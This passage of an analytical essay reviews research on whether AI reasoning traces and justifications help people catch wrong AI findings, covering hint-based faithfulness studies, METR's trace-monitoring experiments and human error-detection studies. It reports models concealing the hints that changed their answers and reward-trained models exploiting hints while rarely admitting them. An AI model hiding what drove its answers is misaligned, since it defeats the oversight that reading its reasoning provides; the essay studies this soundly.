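An AI reviewer might report that a function crashes when it receives an empty list. The trace might show that the model first suspected a different function, then turned to this one because a programmer had left the comment "fix later" beside it. The summary might say only that the model examined two functions and found a problem in the second. The justification would be that the function reads the first item of the list without checking that there is one. Only the trace shows how the comment affected the search, but the justification is the easiest of the three to check.

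*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the APIs for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's models return a short summary instead of the full reasoning trace, and that this summary can omit the substance of the reasoning. Full traces come mainly from open-weight models, which anyone can download. When *ReTrace* (2025) tested ways of displaying traces in a user study, DeepSeek-R1 was one of the very few models that exposed a whole trace. The comments that AI code reviewers post are justifications, as is the collapsible section in Anthropic's Code Review.

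### The argument for showing reasoning

The argument that displayed reasoning lets people catch wrong findings has four premises:

1. The text reflects what produced the finding.
2. A wrong finding usually leaves a visible flaw in the text.
3. The reader can recognise the flaw.
4. The reader looks for it.

The argument works as a general guarantee only if all four premises hold. Even if each premise held for 80% of wrong findings, independently of the others, readers would catch only 41% of them (0.8⁴).

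A justification can still help when premise 1 fails, because a reader can judge an argument on its merits. Mathematicians check a proof without asking how its author discovered the theorem. Similarly, a developer can confirm that a loop runs one step past the end of an array, whatever made the reviewer suspect it.

Premise 1 matters more when the finding is a judgement that nobody can check so directly. If an AI reviewer recommends rejecting a grant proposal and cites weak methods, the applicant may want to know whether their university's name influenced the recommendation. Even a good argument about the methods would not answer that question.

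Premises 3 and 4 are about readers, but researchers can test the first two on the model's text alone.

### Does the text reflect what produced the answer?

Many researchers assume that a model's displayed reasoning reveals how it reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought (written-out reasoning) also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

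*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that the premise can mean more than one thing. A trace is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer, and *complete* if it includes the information from the prompt that shaped the answer. A trace can be necessary without being complete, for example when a model works through the steps it writes down but something in the prompt that it never mentions steered it towards them.

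Researchers test whether a model's displayed reasoning is complete by planting hints. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), described in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

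Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the answer that a text hint suggested, and its trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model explained almost none of the variation. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

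| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

The first row is the most worrying for AI review. A reviewer that rereads a revised program or paper may be able to see its earlier comments. It could repeat a finding because it had made it before, yet present it as a fresh conclusion.

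The percentages are imprecise. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier one, probably because the hints were more explicit and the criteria for acknowledgement were broader. The model may also have changed in the meantime. A second method of classifying the same traces raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. In both studies, however, traces often omitted something that changed the answer.

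Final answers omit far more than reasoning traces do. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt asked only for an answer, not an account of what had influenced it, so this needn't be concealment. But people who use AI reviewers mostly see the final text, and they would learn little from it about such influences.

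Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models answered yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and gave an argument each time. Its own experiments on the small model Qwen3-8B found more cases. Some traces contained no false reason but left out so much of the decision that a reader could not have predicted the model's choice from them.

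To test whether a model needs its written reasoning, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered a step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of error was not the main cause of these differences, since a wrong number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time in harder arithmetic. When the model still reached the right answer on the school problems, it usually didn't mention the error. The written steps therefore mattered little on easy problems but a lot on hard ones. The result also held for a small Llama model, but a third model, trained specifically to reason, carried fewer errors through to its answer.

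### The case for traces on hard tasks

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues that the hint experiments make traces look less informative than they are. A model can copy an answer from a simple hint without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in the trace. But when a task is too complex for the model to do without writing, at least some of the work has to appear in the trace.

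METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests this idea. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that the models could not solve, along with a clue that was often disguised. One clue was a programmer's note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Of the 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to decode without written reasoning, only three had a trace that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue, and METR suspects that even those may be labelling errors.

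A second AI model then read the traces without seeing the clues. It identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. It did about as well on simple clues that often went unacknowledged in the trace, presumably because an answer that appears without a proper derivation looks suspicious.

This is strong evidence that a trace contains the main steps when the model can't complete the task without them. Following a value through four functions to find a bug probably requires such steps. METR's standard is lenient about where the steps came from. A trace passes if it shows them, even if it misstates their source, such as by attributing a number in the clue to a dream. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of admitting that there was a clue, even when the clue was complex.

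METR also kept only clues that a model could decode at least 95% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. The result therefore covers tasks that require written reasoning but are well within the model's ability. An AI reviewer's wrong findings probably come disproportionately from work beyond its ability. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning becomes more common as problems get harder, and more common still on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

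### Do wrong answers leave visible flaws?

Visible flaws in reasoning are a useful warning only if they are common in wrong findings and rare in right ones. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time, and its reasoning has visible flaws in 60% of its wrong findings and 20% of its right ones. Out of 100 findings, 12 wrong ones and 16 right ones have a flaw. A reader who spots every flaw and rejects those findings discards more right findings than wrong ones, and still accepts eight wrong ones. That reader's d′ is only about 1.1.

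Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which also ran the experiment by Palod and colleagues described earlier, has measured how often models give right answers after flawed reasoning traces. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, because ordinary prose is hard to grade step by step. Before giving a path, each model wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, and a program checked whether every step was legal.

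One model solved 79.9% of mazes like those in its training data, and 97.7% of its correct solutions had a fully valid trace. Its correct solutions were less likely to have valid traces in a test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. It solved 16.2% of the hardest of these, and only 51.8% of those solutions had a valid trace. The checker failed any trace with even one illegal step.

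Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions made the mismatch worse in one case. A second model's success rate rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Developers of reasoning models commonly use this kind of training, which typically rewards a correct answer whether or not the steps are valid.

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on traces from other mazes. These models solved about as many mazes as the normal ones, and sometimes far more (95.4% against 62.1% on one unfamiliar type), although none of their traces was valid for the maze being solved. Writing a trace can therefore improve a model's answers even if the steps make no sense to a reader. *State over Tokens* (2025) suggests that the trace works as a memory that the model carries from one step of computation to the next, and that the stored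 information need not match the English meaning of the words.

The group found a similar mismatch in question answering. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models to name the type of question and the relevant facts before answering. On one set of simple reading puzzles, the models gave right answers after wrong traces on about 72% of the problems, and got both right on only 23%. They also gave some wrong answers after correct traces. This second mismatch is easy to see, because the answer contradicts the fact the model just picked out.

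The researchers trained these small models for the purpose, sometimes on deliberately wrong traces, so the rates may not apply to a leading model that reviews code. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) also suggests that the mismatch can be temporary. In its experiments on sorting and comparison, the gap between correct answers and correct traces grew during training and then closed, though it closed later on harder tasks.

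Other evidence partly supports premise 2. *FaithCoT-Bench* contains many wrong answers with faithful reasoning, including 73 on one set of logic problems, so a reader of those traces could in principle find the mistake. When Jia and Mu's models followed a planted error to a wrong answer, the error was also visible. A flaw in a raw trace is therefore some evidence against a finding, but not enough to reject it without further checking. We can infer less from the rates about polished justifications, which leave out most of the false starts.

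### A right finding with a wrong reason

An AI reviewer might correctly report that a function can crash but blame an empty list when the real cause is a missing file. A developer might then confirm that the list is never empty and dismiss the comment, or trust the comment and add a check for empty lists. Either way, the crash remains. Refuting the stated reason should lower confidence in the finding, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

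In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (XAI means explainable AI), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) studied how people respond when an AI's answer, its explanation or both are wrong. They recruited 136 people, mostly with some interest in birds or nature, and used a short test to divide them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person identified 12 birds from photographs, then saw an AI's answer with an explanation, and answered again. The AI identified six birds correctly and six incorrectly, and gave correct explanations for three birds in each group.

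Some people saw written explanations of the AI's answers, and others saw three photographs of supposedly similar birds. An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, whether or not that was the right species. In one case, the AI correctly named a Cerulean Warbler but gave an incorrect explanation, citing a grey head, which that species doesn't have.

When the AI was right and the person had first been wrong, an incorrect explanation mainly discouraged non-experts from switching to the AI's answer. For explanations that used photographs, the published regression implies that non-experts switched about 81% of the time with a correct explanation and 61% with an incorrect one. Experts switched about 30% of the time in both cases. The difference between the groups was similar for written explanations, but only borderline significant. Adding "definitely" or "might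 be" to an explanation made no significant difference.

The AI still greatly improved non-experts' accuracy, from 6% to 46% with written explanations and from 8% to 43% with photographs, though they would have scored 50% by copying every AI answer. Experts improved by about nine points, to between 55% and 57%, which was better than the AI alone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a later study of architectural styles in which incorrect written explanations also lowered the accuracy of people working with an AI.

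### A wrong finding with flawless-looking steps

The bird study also included wrong AI answers with explanations that fitted them. When people first named the right bird and the AI then named a different one, their odds of keeping the right answer were about a quarter as high if the example photographs matched the AI's species than if they didn't. Morrison and colleagues describe the direction of this effect inconsistently, but the regression coefficient is clear, and they conclude that experts recognised wrong advice better when the explanation was also wrong. Part of the effect may come from the materials, since the mismatched photographs sometimes showed the correct species, which revealed the answer. For written explanations, whether the explanation was correct had no significant effect on whether people kept a right answer.

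A model can leave the real cause of a wrong answer out of its displayed reasoning and argue for the answer on other grounds. In Young's experiment, every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 3,115 cases the reasoning trace did not acknowledge the hint that had changed the model's choice. Those traces may have contained other mistakes that a reader could find, but Young did not test for that.

A finding can also be false when every displayed step is true, because the text leaves something out. An AI reviewer might reason that a function reads a user's name, that the user record can be missing, and that the program will then crash. Each statement is correct for the lines under review, but the crash can't happen if all the code that calls the function first checks that the record exists. The developer has to look at that calling code to find the mistake, because even a careful rereading of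 the three steps won't reveal it. A more detailed explanation of the steps would only make the finding look better supported.

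## How non-experts judge answers when they can see the reasoning

Non-experts may struggle to spot a flaw in displayed reasoning, because following an argument critically takes much of the knowledge needed to produce it. Palod and colleagues tested this most directly, since their participants judged answers that few of them could check by solving the problem themselves.

### Exam answers that readers could not check

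The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. The participants were high-school graduates who had studied these subjects, but not to the level of the exam. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the problem and the answer. The other four also saw either R1's raw reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided justification that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation that argued for and against it. A different DeepSeek model wrote the justifications and the two-sided explanations after R1 had answered, with at most 250 words for each side.

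| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

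The values of d′ and c follow from the two acceptance rates. (The paper's tables disagree with each other by about a point in places, so the trace group's rates differ slightly from the ones given earlier.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications are persuasive but not informative, because they raise acceptance of AI answers whether or not the answers are right. The figures fit the claim that they are persuasive. The criterion c is clearly lower with a trace or a one-sided justification than with the answer alone, which means people were readier to accept the answers. But the results for traces don't fit the claim that they are uninformative. People accepted 54% of wrong answers with or without a trace, while a trace raised their acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points, as an informative display would.

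False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, supports the same conclusion. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation. A footnote in the paper attributes this to the participants' limited knowledge, but the other four groups were no more expert and had lower false trust.

The one-sided justification fits the conclusion better. It was the only display that raised acceptance of wrong answers compared with showing the answer alone, but the increase was only 4 points, while acceptance of correct answers rose by 14. Palod and colleagues also describe the two-sided explanation as the only display that led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. However, their figures show that the summary also raised acceptance of correct answers, by 6 points, and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, by 3.

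In one of the paper's examples of a two-sided explanation, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. The case for its answer laid out the derivation. The case against listed possible mistakes, such as computing one step as −1 instead of 1, without attributing any of them to R1. A reader who can't do calculus could still notice that the objections were all hypothetical. If objections to wrong answers tend to identify real mistakes, hypothetical objections are a clue that the answer is right, and a one-sided justification can't provide that clue.

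### What a hundred judgements can settle

Each acceptance rate in the table is based on about 100 judgements, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and a difference between two such rates has a margin of about 14. The five rates for wrong answers span only 11 points, so they could all reflect the same underlying rate. Correct answers were accepted more often with the trace and with the one-sided justification, and both gains are slightly larger than the 14-point margin.

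The differences in d′ are no more certain. The trace group's d′ is 0.42 higher than the answer-only group's, with a rough 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.9. It is only 0.04 higher than the two-sided group's, and the true difference could be about half a unit in either direction. These margins assume that all judgements are independent, although each person made eight.

The significance tests in the paper's appendix all compare a display with the two-sided explanation. None compares the trace with the answer alone, and the conclusion about traces depends on that comparison. Of the twelve tests on accuracy and acceptance, two reached the usual significance threshold. People who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of a correct judgement than people who saw two-sided explanations (p = 0.032), and people who saw one-sided justifications had 73% higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017).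 Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for twelve tests. A simpler comparison in the same appendix estimates the difference in correct judgements at 7.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to +17.0.

The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that traces help non-experts, and almost none that they do harm. The evidence against one-sided justifications is somewhat stronger, and it matters more in practice because most AI reviewers' comments take that form. The choice between traces and two-sided explanations would depend on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right 80% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people would judge 69% of answers correctly with traces and 65% with two-sided explanations, but they would also accept slightly more wrong answers with traces.

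### When the reasoning seemed helpful

After each judgement, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages are detailed enough to work back to acceptance rates for the explanations that people found helpful and those they did not:

| What people saw | Rated helpful | Accepted if helpful: correct / wrong answers | Accepted if unhelpful: correct / wrong answers |
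|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided justification | 83% | 79% / 60% | 50% / 50% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72% | 73% / 45% | 52% / 50% |
| Summary of the trace | 64% | 83% / 71% | 32% / 18% |
| Reasoning trace | 57% | 89% / 84% | 53% / 22% |

People accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, when the trace seemed helpful. They were much more selective when it didn't, rejecting 56 answers, 38 of which were wrong. These cases accounted for almost all of the trace group's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

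One explanation is that readers sometimes noticed something in a trace that seemed wrong, and rejected both the trace and the answer. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. People's sense of having understood the model was a poor guide to whether its answer was correct. They found the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 correct answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones.

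Two-sided explanations show the opposite pattern. People were best at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they found the arguments helpful, and couldn't do so at all when they didn't. Some of these results are based on fewer than 25 judgements, so a larger experiment is needed to confirm the contrast.

### Noticing planted errors

The exam experiment's questions covered only the answers, so we can't tell whether readers saw the flaws in the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked about the reasoning itself. They paid 800 people in the United States to each look at one picture with a short description of a social situation. An AI model had reasoned step by step about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and given a verdict.

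The researchers left the reasoning clean in some scenarios and planted one of three errors in the others. An *omission* removed a step that the verdict depended on and hid the gap. A *contradiction* reversed a claim so that it clashed with an earlier step. A *hallucination* added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system.

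The verdict matched the benchmark's label in half of the cases and contradicted it in the rest. These were moral questions, so a "wrong" verdict is one that most of the benchmark's annotators would reject.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, all cases | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
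| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Readers reported contradictions and hallucinations more than four times as often as they reported errors in clean reasoning, but most of them missed the omissions. A contradiction or an invented detail is visible in the text, while a reader can notice a missing step only by knowing that the argument needs it. Park and colleagues also examined unaltered reasoning from six AI models and found that omissions, the flaw readers were worst at noticing, were the most common of the three errors.

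The columns for right and wrong verdicts show that people reported more errors of every kind when they disliked the conclusion, but also far more errors in clean reasoning. An unwelcome verdict made them readier to report an error, but no better at telling flawed reasoning from clean. Counting a reported error as a hit, d′ fell from about 1.9 with right verdicts to 1.5 with wrong ones for contradictions, and from about 1.3 to 0.6 for omissions. Some of the people who reported errors in clean reasoning may have been right, because an argument that ends in an unacceptable conclusion has presumably gone wrong somewhere, even if it contains none of the three planted errors.

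Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the error agreed with the verdict more (an average of 4.08 versus 3.30) and trusted the system more (3.12 versus 1.99) than those who noticed it. The ratings from people who missed the error were almost the same as those from people who saw reasoning without errors. In 27.5% of the omission cases, people missed the error and gave a high rating for agreement or trust, about twice the rate for the other errors.

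Park and colleagues state that this correlation doesn't show that agreement makes people less attentive. People may stop looking for errors once they agree, or they may agree less once they have found an error. An experiment would have to vary readers' initial opinions to tell these explanations apart.

The researchers also varied how confident the reasoning sounded by inserting words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with the original wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while agreement and trust barely changed. The researchers say confident wording suppressed error detection. However, these rates appear to include cases where the reasoning had no errors, because people reported errors in about 58% of cases with flawed reasoning. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report any error, real or not,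 rather than worse at finding real ones.

### The formats people prefer

A better layout might make reasoning easier to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats on 50 people from university classes. The participants read GPT-5's reasoning on short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, and some versions contained one planted error. People picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time with plain step-by-step reasoning, but only 57.1% of the time with reasoning that set out a plan before carrying it out. They also reported errors in correct reasoning more often with the planned format (19.2% against 7.7%).

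The planned format was still the overall favourite, but only by 13 votes to 11. Most of the other figures are similarly uncertain, because each person saw each format only once in the error-finding task, with or without an error. A difference such as 7.7% against 19.2% is probably two people against five. The gap in locating errors is larger and harder to dismiss. The high success rates may not carry over to real reviews, because the problems were easy enough for a student to solve and people saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could compare a flawed version with a clean one.

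Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, ran a larger study with 204 people. They turned a model's reasoning into an argument map, a diagram with lines linking each conclusion to the points for and against it. On verbal problems, people's trust matched the AI's correctness better with the map than with ordinary text, especially on harder questions, but they found the map more demanding and less satisfying. On visual problems, the map made their trust less accurate, yet they rated it more engaging and helpful.

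Neither study supports a general rule in favour of diagrams or plans, and the best format seems to depend on the task.

### Whether readers look

All of these experiments make people look harder than they might in ordinary use. Park and colleagues asked outright whether the reasoning contained an error, and Palod and colleagues paid for correct judgements. Someone rushing through 15 review comments has no such prompt to look closely.

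There is little direct evidence on whether readers check the answers they are given. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and still miss the error. All 18 studies the paper tabulates examine reliance, but six examine checking and two examine doubt. Researchers usually infer from a change in reliance that people looked more closely, without observing whether they did.

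*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine people chosen for their experience with reasoning models, and eight said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. We can infer almost nothing from this about people who don't already care about traces.

Seeing the reasoning may also change how carefully people check an answer. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them which features had influenced each prediction. These explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which directly made people less likely to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong AI recommendation. But it also led them to consider the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with following wrong recommendations more often. The explanations were not prose reasoning, and the study inferred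 these direct and indirect effects statistically rather than manipulating each one. Still, such opposing effects could explain why displays that clearly influence readers often make little net difference.

Visible reasoning can also change people's impressions of an AI even when it gives them nothing to check. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot. How much trust and empathy they reported depended on whether the chatbot displayed "thinking" before its replies, and on what kind. The study did not measure whether seeing this thinking helped them judge the chatbot's advice.

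### Readers who know the subject well, a little or not at all

Before seeing each AI answer, participants in the exam experiment said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The table shows the share of AI answers they then judged correctly, with false trust in brackets.

| What people saw | Knew it immediately | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
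|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| One-sided justification | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who said they knew the solution did best with no explanation. They had written down their own answer first, so they could compare it with the AI's. They scored low with traces and two-sided explanations, possibly because the extra text confused them. But the percentages imply that each of those scores rests on only 11 to 13 judgements, so the experiment can't show whether any display helps or hurts such readers.

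Other evidence suggests that readers who know a subject well often disregard the AI's reasoning. In the bird study by Morrison and colleagues, the quality of an explanation affected how often non-experts switched to a correct AI answer, but not how often experts did. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), which asked people to compare pairs of AI responses, some participants dismissed or overlooked explanations when they felt sure of the topic. Ignoring an explanation is sensible for someone who can check the claim directly, but riskier for someone who only feels knowledgeable. The exam participants also rated their own knowledge, so some of them may only have felt knowledgeable.

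People who thought they might solve the problem had the most to gain. With the answer alone, they did no better than guessing. They judged between 61% and 64% of answers correctly with traces, one-sided justifications or two-sided explanations, but only 52% with summaries. Palod and colleagues suggest that a short account of the reasoning is especially likely to mislead a reader who is unsure. A simpler explanation may be that people with partial knowledge can check individual steps, and a summary leaves most of them out. But false trust was lower with the summary than with the answer alone, so these results aren't evidence that the summary did harm.

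Palod and colleagues recommend the two-sided explanation for people who could not solve the problem. The raw trace did slightly better on both measures in their table, but a gap of about two points is too small to be meaningful with fewer than 100 judgements per cell. With the one-sided justification, accuracy was 77% among people who knew the solution, 61% among those with partial knowledge and 51% among those with none. This is consistent with readers needing some knowledge of their own to resist a one-sided argument.

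People who could not solve the problem judged at most 59% of answers correctly, even when they could read the reasoning, and guessing would have given them 50%. They were fluent in the language of the subject and had money at stake, but their accuracy was still this low with every display.

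## Evidence that a reader can check

Judging R1's reasoning probably took much of the same knowledge as solving the exam problems. Other explanations are much easier to check. Suppose an AI reviewer reports that a paper gives two different sample sizes, and quotes both sentences with their page numbers. A reader with no training in the subject can confirm the discrepancy in a minute, though finding it unaided might have taken an hour.

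An explanation makes a finding *checkable* if it lets the reader test the finding with less effort than working out the answer alone. That effort includes time and any learning the reader has to do first, so a programmer may be able to check a finding using evidence that is useless to the programmer's client. An explanation that takes a minute to test doesn't help a reader who could settle the question in a minute without it. The easier a finding is to check, the less likely it has to be correct to be worth reporting.

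### Fok and Weld's argument

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use this idea to explain why explanations so seldom improve the decisions people make with an AI's help. They judge success by *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. To do better than both, the person must accept the AI's answer where it is right and override it where it is wrong.
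2. This requires a way to verify individual answers.
3. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which is rarely enough to verify it.
4. For many tasks, no explanation could make the answer cheap to verify.

Their main example of a task that allows verification is a maze. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can follow the line in seconds, while finding the path might mean exploring every corridor. In their example of the opposite, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it, which praise the special effects and the theme. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader has to read the whole review to find that out, which is the original task.

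Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. They classify the explanation in 24 of these as not allowing verification. In 21 of the 24, people working with the AI did not reach complementary performance. In the other three they did, but they also reached it with only the AI's answer and a confidence score. In the remaining five comparisons, the explanation allowed verification and people always reached complementary performance.

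The split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. They counted written rationales as verifiable for trivia questions but unverifiable for logic questions, where a careful reader could arguably check them too. The three exceptions also suggest that premise 2 is too strong. An informative confidence score can help people decide when to override an AI, even if they cannot verify any particular answer.

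Still, the potential benefit of verification is large, and simple to calculate. If an AI is right with probability *a*, a person working alone is right with probability *h*, and the person can always tell whether the AI is right, then together they are right with probability

a + (1 − a)h

Fok and Weld consider an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Someone who scores 80% alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who scores 50% would reach 55%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the second person would reach 90%, ten points more than they would get by accepting all its answers. These figures assume that the AI's mistakes don't fall mainly on problems the person also finds hard.

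Even good evidence often lets a reader verify a claim in only one direction. If the path an AI shows through a maze crosses a wall, its explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. Comparative claims need more evidence. Fok and Weld expect that showing the path to one exit would help a reader very little in judging which of three exits is nearest, while showing the shortest path to each would help a lot. When an AI reviewer calls a bug the most serious in a program, even a perfect demonstration of that bug does not show that it is worse than the others.

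An explanation can also reveal a flaw in the AI's reasoning without showing whether its answer is right. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant lesion that the AI diagnosed correctly. Seven of eight radiologists thought the AI's heat map focused on the wrong part of the image, and seven of the eight kept their original diagnosis of a benign lesion.

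To the objection that an explanation should above all be faithful to the AI's reasoning, Fok and Weld reply that faithfulness may help people learn over time what an AI can do, but matters less for a single decision than a check that works. A more serious objection is that complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is a very demanding standard. An explanation that raises a person's accuracy from 60% to 75% is valuable even if the AI alone would have scored 80%, particularly where the law or the reader's job requires a human decision. The argument therefore doesn't show that explanations a reader can't check are useless.

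It also leaves open how much a reader needs to know. Fok and Weld borrow from research on how groups solve problems, in which a member with the right answer can convince the others only under certain conditions. One condition is that the members who could not solve the problem know enough to recognise a solution. Almost everyone knows enough to check the solution to a maze, but fewer people can check a page of calculus.

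### When people bother to check

Checkable evidence helps only if people check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat the decision to check as a trade-off between effort and reward. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, but it forfeits the reward whenever the AI is wrong. People should therefore check more often when checking takes less effort or when a correct answer is worth more to them. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time and a correct answer pays 50 cents, a check that always finds the right answer is worth 10 cents on average. If a correct answer pays one cent, the same check is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother.

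In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. In most of the studies, a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. When it was wrong, any path it displayed ran through a wall.

| Study | New participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, and whether people saw a highlighted path | The path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
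| 2 | 170 | Highlighted path or written directions | Over-reliance was lower with the highlighted path |
| 3 | 31 | How obvious the path made the AI's error | Over-reliance fell to zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | One cent or 50 cents per correct answer | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Reward that people would give up for easier checking | They gave up more in harder mazes and for clearer explanations |

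The written directions ("left, up, right…") described the same route as the highlighted path, but they did not reduce over-reliance compared with showing no explanation, presumably because tracing them through the maze took a lot of effort. An AI reviewer can therefore give readers everything they need to check a finding and still not reduce their over-reliance. In the fifth study, people gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 to get the highlighted path than to get the written directions.

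The result for medium mazes went against the prediction. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these mazes were not hard enough for the path to save much effort. That may be true, but the theory includes no minimum saving set in advance, so researchers could explain away almost any null result the same way. The studies also recorded which exit people chose but not whether they followed the path, so we can only infer that they checked it.

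The bonus result seems to conflict with Haduong and Smith's experiment, in which higher stakes did not make people better at judging hotel reviews. A likely reason is that nobody could check whether a review was genuine. Higher stakes can make people willing to put effort into checking, but only when they have a way to check.

These mazes were also an ideal case because every wrong answer contained a visible error. That is far from true of the reasoning traces and justifications described earlier. The blue path even marked the error for the reader, but only 15 people saw that path. An AI that could reliably mark its own mistakes could leave them out of its findings. A separate program can sometimes mark them instead. It is easy to automate checking whether a path crosses a wall, or whether a quotation appears in the document it is attributed to.

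### Sources that most people never opened

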